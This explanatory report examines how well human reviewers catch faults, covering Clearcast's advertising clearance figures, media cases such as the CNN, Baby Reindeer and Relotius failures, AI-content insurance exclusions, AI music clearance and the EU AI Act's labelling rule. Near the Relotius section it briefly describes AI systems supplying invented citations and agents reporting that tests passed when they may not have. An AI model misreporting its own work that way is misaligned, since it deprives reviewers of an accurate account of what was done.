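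The number of filmed ads more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of scripts hardly changed. Clearcast gives no reason alongside the figure. A boom in television advertising can't explain the increase, because The Media Leader reports that spending on it fell by 1.2% in 2025.

Agencies may have made more versions of each ad. Spending on addressable television, where different households see different ads during the same programme, grew by 26.9% in the last quarter of the year. New restrictions on advertising less healthy food probably added some submissions too. Clearcast's *LHF Less Healthy Foods* told agencies to resubmit ads cleared before 1 October 2025 if they had booked airtime after that date. These resubmissions could only have affected the count for the last three months of the year.

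The method of counting may also have changed. Clearcast moved all its clearance work to a new computer system during 2024. Clearcast's *The Library* mentions that this system also holds material submitted for other services. If the 2025 total includes some of that material, the increase in clearance work was smaller than it looks.

Clearcast's staff grew more slowly than its workload, from more than 60 in 2022 to 67 in July 2025, according to the company's *Football, fundraisers and fringe*. If 33 of them were still clearing ads, the average time per script or video would have fallen from about 40 minutes to about 25. Reviewers may manage this without missing more problems if many of the new items are small variations on ads they already know. But Clearcast has complained that amended ads force its staff to repeat the checks on flashing, on-screen text and claims.

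### Why the published rates differ

Clearcast and the ASA both describe upheld rulings as a tiny percentage of ads, but they divide by different totals.

| Published rate | Upheld rulings | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Clearcast, 2022) | 22 | 30,501 ads cleared in 2022 |
| under 0.1% (Clearcast, 2024) | 13 | over 30,000 final ads approved in 2024 |
| 0.03% (ASA, 2025) | 15 | filmed ads that Clearcast saw in 2024 |
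| 0.02% (Clearcast, 2025) | probably 15 | probably the 103,000 filmed ads seen in 2025 |

The ASA divided one year's rulings by the previous year's ads. Clearcast doesn't explain how it got 0.02%, but it may have rounded up from 0.015%, which is 15 out of 103,000.

The number of upheld rulings fell by about a third, from 22 in 2022 to 15 in 2025. Clearcast's *Building Trust in UK TV advertising* puts the 0.07% for 2022 and the 0.02% for 2025 in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that errors fell by about 70%. The percentage fell further than the number of rulings because the 2025 figure uses a larger and probably different total.

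The most useful denominator is the number of final ads approved, because only an approved ad can be a miss. The total number of filmed ads seen includes rough cuts and versions that Clearcast rejected, so it can count the same ad several times. In 2024, there was roughly one upheld ruling for every 2,300 approved ads, a rate of about 0.04%. The radio rate is about 0.02% (6 out of 36,476 scripts), but it isn't comparable because it is based on scripts reviewed rather than ads approved.

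### Why an upheld ruling is not a miss rate

A faulty ad normally becomes an upheld ruling only if someone notices the fault, complains and persuades the ASA to investigate formally. The ASA can also act on its own monitoring. In the quarter to mid-May 2025, the ASA itself accounted for 22% of complaints across all media and consumers for 44%, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Advertising Quarterly* (2025).

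Viewers also notice offensive ads more easily than misleading ones, because few people can tell, for example, that a shampoo company's laboratory test was badly designed. In 2025, the ASA dealt with 4,227 complaints that broadcast ads were offensive and 2,406 that they were misleading. An unsupported claim that gets past Clearcast's demand for evidence could therefore stay on air without attracting any complaint.

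Few cases reach a formal ruling. The ASA resolved 4,276 broadcast cases in 2025 and investigated 71 of them. It handled 38 formally and upheld 28 of those. It handled the other 33 informally, and 30 of those ended with some action. The 28 upheld cases outnumber the 21 upheld rulings in the ASA's comparison with the clearance services, perhaps because one ruling can settle several cases. Many complaints are about ads that break no rule, so the thousands of cases the ASA didn't investigate shouldn't be counted as misses.

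The informal cases are more of a problem for the published rates, which exclude them. According to Clearcast's guide, the ASA handles a case informally when it sees a straightforward breach and the advertiser and Clearcast agree to simple changes. The published rates therefore leave out some of the plainest mistakes. Including the informal cases would roughly double the number of broadcast cases in 2025, from 28 to 58.

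Unreported breaches could raise the error rate. Nobody knows what proportion of breaches the ASA rules on, but if it were only one in ten, the 13 upheld rulings of 2024 would represent 130 faulty ads among the roughly 30,000 that Clearcast approved. The error rate would then be 0.43%, or about one ad in 230, instead of 0.04%.

Even that would not give the detection rate, *d*, which also depends on how many faulty ads the agencies submitted. The 13 rulings are consistent with very different rates. If agencies submitted 1,000 faulty ads and 130 got through, Clearcast stopped or corrected 870, so *d* was 87%. If they submitted only 200 and 130 got through, Clearcast stopped or corrected 70, so *d* was 35%.

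Subtracting approved ads from filmed ads doesn't give a usable estimate of faulty submissions either, because many of the extra films are rough cuts of ads that Clearcast later approved. False alarms are just as hard to count, because an agency that considers a change unnecessary may make it anyway to keep its broadcast date, rather than appeal.

### What the regulator and the reviewers disagree about

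In the ASA's comparisons for both 2021 and 2025, misleadingness was the most common reason for disagreeing with Clearcast about television ads, ahead of insufficient evidence, harm and offence. Radio was similar in 2025, when four of the six upheld rulings were about a misleading impression and two were about insufficient evidence. But none of the three upheld radio rulings in 2021 was about misleadingness.

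An ad can mislead even if the advertiser has evidence for every statement in it. A reviewer has to predict how an ordinary viewer will understand the ad, and competent reviewers can disagree. The ASA calls these cases a "difference of opinion". More time per ad would help a reviewer who had overlooked a missing document, but it might not help one who had read everything and judged the overall impression differently.

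A 2021 Sainsbury's campaign shows how a reviewer makes such a judgement. The supermarket wanted to say, "What's better for you is better for the planet too." Advertisers may not make a general health claim about a food unless an authorised specific claim supports it, and when they make an environmental claim, they must explain what the product is better than. Clearcast suggested tying the health claim to the official advice to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day. The agency supported the environmental claim with research on the government's recommended diet, and an on-screen note showed viewers where to find the sources. Viewers complained that the environmental claims were misleading, but the ASA investigated and dismissed the complaints. Clearcast chose this case to promote its advice service, so it is weak evidence of how often such judgements succeed.

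Reviewers can also recognise a problem but restrict the ad too little. Mondaq's *Cheesy ad side stepped Clearcast but was strung up by the ASA* describes a frightening video-on-demand ad that Clearcast had restricted to after 9pm. Eight people complained, and the ASA decided that the ad was unsuitable for general audiences even at that hour.

Clearcast uses fixed conventions for some recurring judgements. If an ad offers "up to £100 off", at least 10% of the products must have the full discount. Staff read "can" as "always will" and "could" as "sometimes will", and ask for different evidence for each. Reviewers can apply these conventions quickly and consistently, but they don't cover every impression that words, pictures and music might create together.

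Clearcast's managing director, Sam Smith, uses a similar distinction to decide what to automate. In a December 2025 piece, *A Christmas Carol for TV Advertising*, she says she wants AI to compare versions of an ad and match evidence to claims. She would leave an expert to judge whether animated beavers in a whisky ad were too appealing to children.

### Conditions that help the reviewers

A typical ad lasts about 30 seconds, so a reviewer can watch it several times and compare each claim with its evidence. The advertiser has to supply that evidence before Clearcast approves the script, and the reviewer can wait for it. A doctor checking an AI-drafted message may have to look for the evidence in the patient's record while the patient waits for an answer.

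Clearcast, the agencies and the ASA also work from the same written code, and many of the agencies are repeat customers. In 2022, 25 of the 33 people clearing ads had their own portfolios of agencies, which gave them a chance to learn what each agency tended to get wrong. The agencies also learn from Clearcast, which trained more than 1,000 people from the industry in 2024.

The close relationship creates a risk of lenient checks, because Clearcast's owners earn money when ads go on air and its staff deal with the same customers every week. But the owners also have a reason to want strict checks, since the communications regulator Ofcom can penalise a broadcaster that repeatedly airs ads that breach the code.

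Reviewers also find out about some of their mistakes. When the ASA investigates a television ad, Clearcast has to explain why it approved the ad. If the ASA upholds the complaint, Clearcast reviews how it reached its decision and takes the ruling into account in future clearances. But this feedback is slow. Taylor Wessing found that, across all media, an average of 170 days passed between an ad's publication and the ruling, by which time reviewers may have approved other ads with the same fault. Feedback also tends to come in clusters when the regulator focuses on a subject. In 2022, five of the rulings upholding complaints concerned environmental claims, and that November Clearcast ran a webinar to teach advertisers how to get such claims right.

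## Claims that got past clearance

When a dispute reaches court, lawyers can demand the reviewers' messages and question the reviewers under oath. Court records can therefore describe a single check in far more detail than complaint statistics do. So does a German news magazine's inquiry into a reporter who deceived its fact-checkers for years. In these cases, the check failed in one or more of five ways:

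- The reviewers did not notice the problem.
- They noticed it but misjudged it.
- They relied on evidence from a maker who was wrong or dishonest.
- Somebody warned them, and they or their managers went ahead anyway.
- The public saw material that somebody had changed or added outside the approved version.

### A line that contradicted the novel

The Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* (2020) adapts a 1983 novel by Walter Tevis about a fictional American chess player. In the last episode, a commentator mentions a real player, Nona Gaprindashvili, and says she "has never faced men". The novel also mentions her at this point, but calls her "a player who had met all these Russian Grandmasters many times before". Gaprindashvili sued. According to her complaint, she had played at least 59 men by 1968, when the scene takes place, including at least ten grandmasters.

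Netflix conceded that the line was inaccurate (US District Court, Central District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and Denying Motion to Strike*, 2022). But it argued that viewers don't take a line in a work of fiction as fact, and that the error was minor. The judge let the defamation claim proceed, and the two sides settled later that year on undisclosed terms.

The novel on which the series was based had the correct information. A reviewer may have overlooked the change or thought it harmless, but anyone who compared the novel with the script could have found the contradiction in minutes. Neither a chain-of-title check nor a name search would have revealed it, because neither compares the two texts. An AI-written summary can also add a false detail to what an accurate source says, and comparing the summary with the source will catch it.

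A lawyer cannot find some faults by reviewing the finished work. In September 2025, for example, an American appeals court reinstated a jury's verdict that Disney was liable for a contractor's infringement of visual effects software during the making of *Beauty and the Beast* (2017), according to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age*.

### "This is a true story"

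In the Netflix drama *Baby Reindeer* (2024), the writer Richard Gadd plays a version of himself who is stalked by a woman called Martha. Viewers soon noticed online that Martha resembled Fiona Harvey, a Scottish law graduate. The series presents Martha as a twice-convicted stalker with a five-year prison sentence. Harvey has reportedly never been convicted of stalking, and Netflix executives later clarified that the real person had instead been subject to a court order, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away*. Harvey sued for defamation.

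The case depends largely on the series' opening title card, which reads "This is a true story". Gadd's earlier stage play had used the looser "based on a true story". A disclaimer at the end of each episode says that the makers fictionalised the series for dramatic purposes, but the judge decided that the opening card outweighed it, according to MLRC's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

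Gadd reportedly had concerns about the card. Mondaq's *Netflix's Baby Reindeer Prances Its Way Into Court On Defamation Claims* quotes the judge's view that, if Netflix insisted on the card despite those concerns, it showed "a reckless disregard of whether statements in the series were false". Under American law, public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

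Nobody has proved any of this at trial. In October 2026, an appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Netflix's appeal, which had delayed the case for about a year. Harvey, who is seeking more than $150 million, then filed an amended complaint 20 pages longer than the original, according to Patton (2026) in *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint*. A jury trial is due in May 2027, according to C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*.

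The closing disclaimer suggests that somebody at Netflix had recognised the risk. If so, the mistake, if a jury finds there was one, was to expect viewers to believe the disclaimer rather than the card. The card also made every other scene riskier, because a dramatic exaggeration is easier to defend in a story that admits to being partly invented. A reviewer who checked the script line by line could have found the card and each scene acceptable without considering how they affected each other.

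### Three departments approve a CNN report

In November 2021, CNN broadcast a five-minute report about Afghans who faced huge fees for help in escaping the Taliban. It named only one security contractor, Zachary Young, a US Navy veteran. As evidence of his prices, the reporter, Alex Marquardt, showed viewers a message in which Young quoted $75,000 to drive five or six passengers from Kabul to Pakistan. But Young said corporate sponsors hired him and that he never took money directly from Afghans.

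CNN required certain reports to be approved by its legal, standards and editorial departments, known internally as the Triad. In messages, staff called its story about evacuating Afghans "a mess" and "full of holes like Swiss cheese", according to a 2024 appeal ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Sufficiently Alleged Knowing/Reckless Falsehood in CNN Story About Evacuating Afghans*. A few hours before publication, Young told Marquardt that the reporting contained factual errors. The Triad approved the story. At the trial, a senior director of standards acknowledged under oath that he had approved a "three-quarters true" story, as Michigan Public's *CNN settles lawsuit after $5 million defamation verdict* (2025) reports.

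The words "black market" did much of the damage. They appeared in the presenter's introduction and in an on-screen banner beneath Young's name and picture, but not in the story itself. Jurors learned that CNN had resolved the questions about the story but had not reviewed the banners and introductions as rigorously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury finds CNN defamed security consultant in Afghanistan evacuation report* (2025). The Triad had cleared the script, but the audience also saw the introduction and banner.

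A full review of the banner might not have helped. CNN employees testified that they took "black market" to mean an unregulated market, and a reviewer who shared that understanding would have let it through. The appeal judges thought there was "no doubt" that the term implied illegality.

A few months after the broadcast, when Young's lawyers threatened to sue, a substitute presenter apologised on air for the term. Young sued anyway. In January 2025, a Florida jury awarded him $5 million and found that he could also receive punitive damages. CNN settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury set those punitive damages.

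The reviewers' written doubts became some of Young's best evidence, because they suggested that CNN knew the story was weak. A record of review protects the publisher only if it also shows how the doubts were resolved. A hospital or law firm that logs a reviewer's concerns about an AI draft but sends the draft unchanged creates the same kind of evidence against itself.

Still, Young's lawyers chose these messages as exhibits. Journalists are often rude about each other's drafts, and one of the editors testified that his complaint that the story was "80 percent emotion" was about the storytelling, not the reporting. Without the messages about other CNN reports, including those that turned out well, it's hard to know how unusual these doubts were.

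### A reporter who supplied his own evidence

Claas Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for the German news magazine Der Spiegel and its website, first as a freelancer from 2014 and then as a staff reporter from April 2017. He won many awards. In December 2018, the magazine announced that he had been making things up, and it appointed a three-member commission to find out how. *The Relotius Scandal*, by commission member Fehrle, reports that the commission checked his work and found almost all the articles inaccurate or completely false.

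Der Spiegel was better equipped to prevent this than almost any other publication. Its fact-checking department employed 60 people, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star*, and checked every article in the magazine.

The commission's final report, which the magazine published as Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), describes how Relotius handled the checkers. He drew their attention to minor points, saying that he was unsure and asking them to look again. Elsewhere he told them not to bother searching, because the local police had given him the information. When a detail was contradictory or impossible to verify, he often said that he had seen it himself or had read it in files on the spot. Colleagues liked him and thought of him as a quiet man full of self-doubt. (The commission heard only their side, because Relotius declined through his lawyer to be interviewed.)

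A 2017 article by Relotius about a small town in Minnesota began with a sign at the town's entrance that read "Mexicans keep out". The sign never existed (WRVO, 2018). A checker in an office in Germany could confirm that the town existed, where it was and how its residents had voted, but had only Relotius's word for the sign. If his notes also mentioned it, that would show only that he had written the same thing twice. Checking a story against its maker's own notes tests only whether the two are consistent, so a false claim can pass.

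The magazine more or less acknowledged this at the time. A blog post, *Advice for Der Spiegel*, quotes the magazine's statement that reporting on the ground depended on the "fundamental trust" that editors place in journalists. The post points out that the magazine also promised in that statement to check every fact in an article, and that the two claims could not both be true.

Relotius also got past scrutiny by raising doubts in the articles himself. Klaus Brinkbäumer, the former editor-in-chief, told the commission that he had wondered about two articles. In one, a woman of nearly 100 living in the United States commented on German domestic politics. The other opened with a scene that seemed too perfect to Brinkbäumer, who knew from his own reporting how prison interviews in countries like Iraq tend to go. But each article raised the same doubt he had, and he let both articles pass.

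The limits of what a checker can do from a desk explain only part of the failure. In November 2015, a reader who worked as an editor for specialist magazines checked one of the articles and emailed the magazine a calm, detailed list of errors. Secretaries forwarded the email that day to Brinkbäumer and to the head of Relotius's section. The commission found no sign that anybody replied. The fact-checking department had approved statements that an outsider could disprove with a simple Google search. Burksblog's *Fakten versus literarische Qualität* (2019) quotes the commission's list of systemic factors, which includes the department's failure to find errors that might have exposed Relotius, the pressure of journalism prizes, and the way the magazine handled mistakes.

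Other warnings failed for more ordinary reasons. A resident of the Minnesota town wrote to the magazine on Twitter in April 2017, calling the article fiction, and nobody noticed. In July 2018, another reader suspected that Relotius had invented a story about an execution witness, and sent an annotated copy to Relotius himself. He answered the next day, apparently grateful for her interest, and she stopped worrying. He also tried to interfere with the online publication or English translation of at least six articles. Translation would have made them much easier for the Americans he wrote about to read.

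Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, finally exposed Relotius. The magazine had assigned both men to a story about the US-Mexico border, against Moreno's wishes. Moreno doubted Relotius's part of it and, on his own initiative, tracked down the people and places Relotius had described. This gave him evidence that hadn't come through Relotius, which the checkers had lacked. His managers were slow to believe him, and some people suspected he was jealous. Almost two weeks after Moreno sent his first evidence, the section published a cover story on climate change with three significant passages that Relotius had falsified.

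The department's approval may have helped to protect Relotius. Christian Krug, a former editor of the magazine *Stern*, told the commission that members of a prize jury had wondered whether one of the stories could be true, and that Brinkbäumer, a fellow juror, had replied that the fact-checkers had been through it. Brinkbäumer denied that the jury had discussed the truth of the articles, another witness supported him, and Krug then qualified his account. Even so, approval by fact-checkers could easily lead people to stop questioning a story too soon.

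The scandal badly damaged the magazine's reputation. The checker responsible for Relotius's articles left at his own request, and two of Relotius's former superiors gave up their posts as head of section and editor-in-chief. Reporters must now document their research more fully, in a form others can verify, and an ombudsman's office follows up readers' doubts. Fehrle believes these rules, if followed, make another such case practically impossible, but allows that a pessimist might say faking has only become harder. Much depends on whether the documents let the checker reach someone other than the reporter, as a recording or a working telephone number does. Another page of the reporter's notes adds little.

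When a language model writes a report and supplies its own citations, the reviewer is in much the same position as Relotius's checkers. If the report matches the model's summary of a source, the reviewer learns only that the model is consistent. Opening the source itself would expose invented precedents like those some lawyers have filed in court.

It is harder to check statements about events that only the AI system had access to. An agent may report that it ran a test and the test passed. An AI scribe may write that a patient denied having chest pain, when nobody kept a recording of the visit. To check either statement, the reviewer needs a log or recording that the model did not write. Such statements can be false without any intent to deceive. A draft that labels a few sentences as uncertain could also draw the reviewer's attention away from errors in the others, as Relotius deliberately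 did to his checkers.

### Which failures more time would have fixed

An organisation that discovers a miss may respond by giving reviewers more time. In these cases, that would often have been the wrong remedy.

| How the check failed | Example | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | The line about Gaprindashvili | Yes, if the reviewer used it to compare the script with the novel |
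| Noticed and misjudged | CNN's "black market"; perhaps the *Baby Reindeer* title card | Not much. Someone outside the team might have read the words differently |
| Wrong or dishonest maker | The sign in Minnesota | Only if the checker used it to contact people in the town |
| Warning ignored | Young's message to CNN; Moreno's evidence | No. Somebody with the power to stop publication had to act |
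| Added outside the approved version | CNN's banner and introductions | Only if the reviewers had seen the complete broadcast |

CNN appears three times because several things went wrong at once, which is probably common in cases that end badly. An ambiguous phrase in a banner might not have led to a trial if the story had named several contractors, or if someone had acted on Young's message.

### Claims that are not errors

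People also sue over works that contain no fault. In 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the documentary series *Tiger King* had made fair use of a cameraman's video, according to The Law Reporters' *Netflix Wins Again as US Court Dismisses ‘Tiger King’ Copyright Challenge* (2026). In October of that year, another upheld a ruling that the Apple TV series *Servant* had not copied an earlier film, according to AppleInsider's *Appeals court upholds Apple TV's 'Servant' plagiarism lawsuit win* (2026). A more thorough reviewer could not have found an infringement in either work, because there was none. The reviewer might have foreseen a dispute, but the only sure way to avoid one is to remove material that the producer is entitled to use, which would be a false alarm.

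The documentary *Orgasm Inc.* is a less clear-cut example. The wellness company it examined, OneTaste, sued Netflix, alleging that it falsely implied that OneTaste condoned violence and that a former employee had been raped and abused there. Stracher Law's *Court says, not that kind of fantasy* describes how Netflix pointed to its interviews, earlier news reports, documentary research and attempts to get OneTaste's side. A California appeals court ruled for Netflix in November 2025.

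This was a success for the people who had prepared and checked the film, but it doesn't prove that every statement in the film was true. OneTaste, as a public figure, had to present clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, according to Loeb & Loeb's *OneTaste Incorporated v. Netflix, Inc* (2025). A publisher that has done careful research can win under that standard even if it got something wrong. Sound clearance therefore catches some errors and makes the remaining ones easier to defend.

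Settlements are harder still to interpret, because a studio can settle a claim it expects to win to save the cost of a defence. A tattooist sued over *The Hangover Part II* because a character's facial tattoo resembled the one he had designed for the boxer Mike Tyson, and the studio settled. *Protect Your Film Project by Considering Possible Errors & Omissions (E&O)* (Patten, 2020), an article for film-makers, gives the suit as an example of something a script clearance report might have caught if the script had described the tattoo well enough. That may be right, but the settlement alone doesn't show that the tattooist would have won.

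### Why the public cases can't give a rate

The legal standard affects which failures become public. Because public figures have to prove actual malice, their lawyers look for overruled warnings. A suit over an honest oversight is more likely to fail early, before anyone has to hand over internal messages. Publicly documented cases therefore probably overrepresent ignored warnings relative to oversights, which may be far more common in practice.

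The size of the audience also affects whether anyone notices an error. Netflix announced that 62 million households had watched *The Queen's Gambit* in its first month, and several news outlets and many viewers noticed the mistake about Gaprindashvili. The same line in an obscure film might never have been noticed. An AI-drafted message to a single patient has only one reader, who may not be able to recognise an error.

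Der Spiegel's commission also followed up numerous tips about writers other than Relotius. It found one more proven forger, who had contributed more than 40 articles, two of which contained serious fabrications. But it could not finish checking every tip, and it wasn't examining a random sample of the magazine's work. The department let through nearly all of Relotius's articles, so its detection rate, *d*, was close to zero for him, but the rate for everyone else is unknown.

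The successes are even harder to count. A lawyer who changes a surgeon's name in a script prevents a claim, as does a checker who asks a reporter for a telephone number and gets the paragraph withdrawn. The production company may keep a note of the change, but no court or newspaper will report it.

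## What insurers and EU rules ask of human review of AI output

Insurers and lawmakers have had to decide how much to rely on human review of AI output without knowing how often reviewers catch faults. Some insurers now exclude claims arising from AI content, no matter who approved it. Others cover AI content but expect the company to clear it in the usual way. EU law lets a publisher leave the AI label off a text if a competent person has examined its substance and somebody takes responsibility for it.

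### Exclusions in general liability policies

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so insurers treated a claim over an AI-written advertisement like any other. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and it is ending, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*

Much of the change concerns general liability insurance, which ordinary businesses buy against injuries, property damage and some claims about their advertising. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. Its form CG 40 48, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and copyright infringement in an advertisement, when it arises out of generative AI. Form CG 40 47 also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions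 for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big "I". Both forms have been available since January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to use them.

CG 40 48 makes no exception for content that a person has checked. Suppose a furniture shop's policy includes the form, and the manager carefully checks and approves an AI-written advertisement that turns out to defame a competitor. The shop could argue that the claim arose from the manager's decision to publish, but the form contains no wording that restores cover when a person has approved the content.

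Many insurers have prepared to use these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, and it measures filings in individual states, so it doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies.

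Actual use of the forms seems to be patchier. Before they took effect, a co-founder of Testudo, which planned to sell cover for the resulting gap, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. But in September 2026, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market with no clear standard. Two months later, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies.

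The exclusions are weak evidence that human review fails, because insurers have few losses to study. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes an analysis of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. Fenwick adds that insurers find AI systems opaque and worry about large-scale harm. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault could lead many of them to file claims at once.

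### Exclusions and cover in E&O policies

The two standard forms matter less to film producers, who rely on E&O insurance for claims about content. But some E&O policies now have their own AI exclusions, which can be broader.

The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for its E&O policies and for policies that protect directors and the managers of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints the wording, which applies to claims arising from any use of AI "by any person or entity". It specifically excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to detect AI content that came from someone else, and claims over inadequate AI procedures or training. A publisher would therefore have no cover for a claim over a freelancer's AI-made illustration, whether it never checked the illustration or checked it and failed to recognise it as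 AI.

Small differences in wording could decide a case. Suppose an editor uses AI to patch the background of an interview, and the interviewee later sues over something the narrator said. Under Berkley's exclusion, the producer could argue that the claim didn't arise from the patch. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI, which leaves less room for that argument. The firm advises customers to negotiate such wording before they sign.

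At least one media insurer has gone the opposite way. On 30 July 2026, the specialist insurer CFC (2026) added wording to its media policy to confirm that the policy can still cover claims for defamation or infringement of intellectual property when AI helped to create the content. In its announcement, which is marketing material, CFC does not say what checks a customer must carry out.

| Wording | Type of policy | Effect on claims arising from AI content |
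|---|---|---|
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Removes cover for personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | E&O and two kinds of management liability | Removes cover for almost any claim linked to AI |
| CFC's 2026 wording | Media liability, including E&O | Confirms that the policy can still respond |

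A company may not know in advance which of its policies a claim will fall under. Fenwick notes that a complaint about AI-written marketing copy could fall under technology E&O, media liability or general liability, depending on how the person suing describes it. If only one of those policies has an AI exclusion, the company could be insured against some versions of a complaint about the same approved text but not others.

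### Questions from underwriters and studios

Media underwriters who accept AI content tend to ask for the checks they already know. In Overman's *How AI is Changing the Need for Media Liability Coverage*, Tyler Peterson of Hiscox says a company should have the same clearance procedures for AI content as for human work. Chris Cooper of QBE wants a written policy that tells staff when they may use generative AI and when they must disclose it to their editors. The article is undated, and its statement that insurers were not excluding AI is no longer true of the whole market. Peterson's advice still fits much of the traditional checklist. For example, a researcher can check the names in a script against medical directories whether a person or a model wrote it.

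Insurers have begun to ask about AI on application forms. Philadelphia Indemnity asks what share of an applicant's revenue comes from AI software or services, and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe E&O questionnaires that cover policies on AI use, staff training and human-in-the-loop protocols. Like the older clearance forms, these questionnaires are about the company's procedures, so a truthful answer doesn't show how carefully anyone reads the drafts.

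Film underwriters are starting to ask whether AI was used in the footage, score or script, according to gen-ai.news' *You Don't Have to Use AI in Your Film* (2026). The piece summarises an article by a producer who also sells software for tracking records of AI use. A producer may not know the answer, because an editor might fill in part of a background with AI and not mention it, or a composer's software might generate part of the music. Freelancers often leave before anyone assembles the paperwork. A film-maker who used no AI may therefore also need records to show it.

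Netflix sets conditions for using AI in productions. According to the trade magazine Broadcast, these include using tools that do not train on production data, keeping generated material out of the final deliverables, and getting consent before replacing a performance. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reports that producers must raise a planned use with Netflix if they can't confirm that it meets the conditions. Some uses need written approval, such as entering unreleased scripts or cast members' personal details into an AI tool. A lawyer who watched only the finished programme could not tell that someone had uploaded the script.

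### Legal risks that are invisible in the output

Suppose the producer of the Pittsburgh café scene can't afford the pop song on the radio and commissions a new one, which the composer makes with an AI music service. A lawyer can listen to the track, read the service's terms and have software compare the recording with known songs. But the lawyer can't tell by listening which recordings the developer used to train the model, and the software can't compare the track with songs missing from its database. The lawyer faces the same difficulty if the art department covers the mural with an AI-generated picture.

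The law firm Macfarlanes identifies three unresolved questions about AI music: whether training a model on recordings counts as copying them, who (if anyone) is the author of the output, and whether an output that resembles an existing work infringes it. Resemblance may look like the only question that matters to the film, because its producer didn't train the model.

The training data can also affect a dispute about resemblance. To prove infringement in the United States, the owner of a song must show that the defendant had access to it and that the new work is substantially similar. A composer who never heard the song can use that as a defence. The insurance broker Gallagher warns that using AI could take away this defence, presumably because the developer may have trained the model on the song without the composer knowing.

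Chris Castle, who writes as an advocate for rights holders, argues in Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) that AI tracks are harder to clear than samples. A producer can usually find the owners of a sampled song and recording and ask them for a licence, but the works behind an AI track may be impossible to identify without expensive litigation. Castle concludes that the AI company should carry the risk, rather than the music supervisor who chooses songs for a film.

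Castle also thinks the services' contracts give producers too little. Suno, an AI music service, says it owns songs made on its free plan and that paying subscribers own theirs. But it warns subscribers that their songs may not be eligible for copyright. Castle compares this to a quitclaim, in which a seller hands over whatever rights they have without promising that they have any. Film producers normally need a warranty from whoever supplies the music, and their distributors and insurers rely on it.

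According to Castle, underwriters have already added AI questions to their forms, and nearly all of their procedures make AI music very hard to insure. He thinks a workable arrangement would need several things:

- a model trained only on music that the developer owns, has licensed or can use because it is in the public domain
- records that prove nothing else went into the model
- tests that compare each output with existing songs
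- a promise by the supplier to pay if someone sues.

The records would help in court, because a developer who can prove that a song was never in the training data has a good defense against a claim that the model copied it. But Castle suggests hiring a composer instead of using such a model, which would be smaller, more expensive and less versatile, and could still produce output that resembles someone's work.

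Castle's account of the problem is stronger than his account of the insurance market. He quotes no underwriter's questionnaire or refusal, and about seven weeks later CFC announced that its media policy could cover claims over AI-assisted content. CFC could still reject a production that relied on music of unknown origin, so the announcement doesn't refute him.

### Licences and indemnities

AI music companies have started getting permission from rights holders. In October 2025, Universal Music Group settled its lawsuit against the AI company Udio and licensed music for a new service trained on "licensed and authorized" material, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Warner Music made agreements with Udio and Suno the following month, according to Making Scene's *There Are Humans Inside the WAV File*. In August 2026, the music company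 BMG announced an alliance with Suno, according to Making Scene's *AI Licensing Is Becoming a Contract Business*.

These deals address the complaint that developers took music without asking. They may be of limited use to film-makers, because some of the licensed services restrict what users can do with a track outside the service ("walled gardens"). The law firm Venable (2026) says professional users need commercial warranties and files they can download and edit, and suggests separate permissions for private play and professional production. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, argues that AI will "democratize" music by giving more people the tools to make it. That may be true of making songs for pleasure, but a film producer also has to show an insurer and a distributor where the song came from.

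Generated images are somewhat easier to clear. Film lawyers writing for the International Documentary Association advise clients to choose models trained on licensed material, and cite Adobe and Getty as examples of companies that say they offer them. Many such companies also promise to pay the legal costs if a copyright owner sues a user over a generated image.

An indemnity of this kind places the cost on the company that knows most about the training data, giving it a reason to be careful. But it doesn't help a reviewer find the problem, and like a film producer's indemnity, it is worth only what the company giving it can pay. Castle's checklist for music supervisors therefore includes whether the company could afford to pay and whether its terms of service contradict the promise.

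Film clearance has always depended partly on information that isn't on the screen, such as the writer's notes and the chain-of-title documents. With an AI-generated track, there may be no equivalent person to ask or document to request. This is mostly a problem for establishing ownership. A physician, for example, can judge whether a drafted message gives good advice without knowing which texts the developer used to train the model.

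### When human review removes an AI label

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

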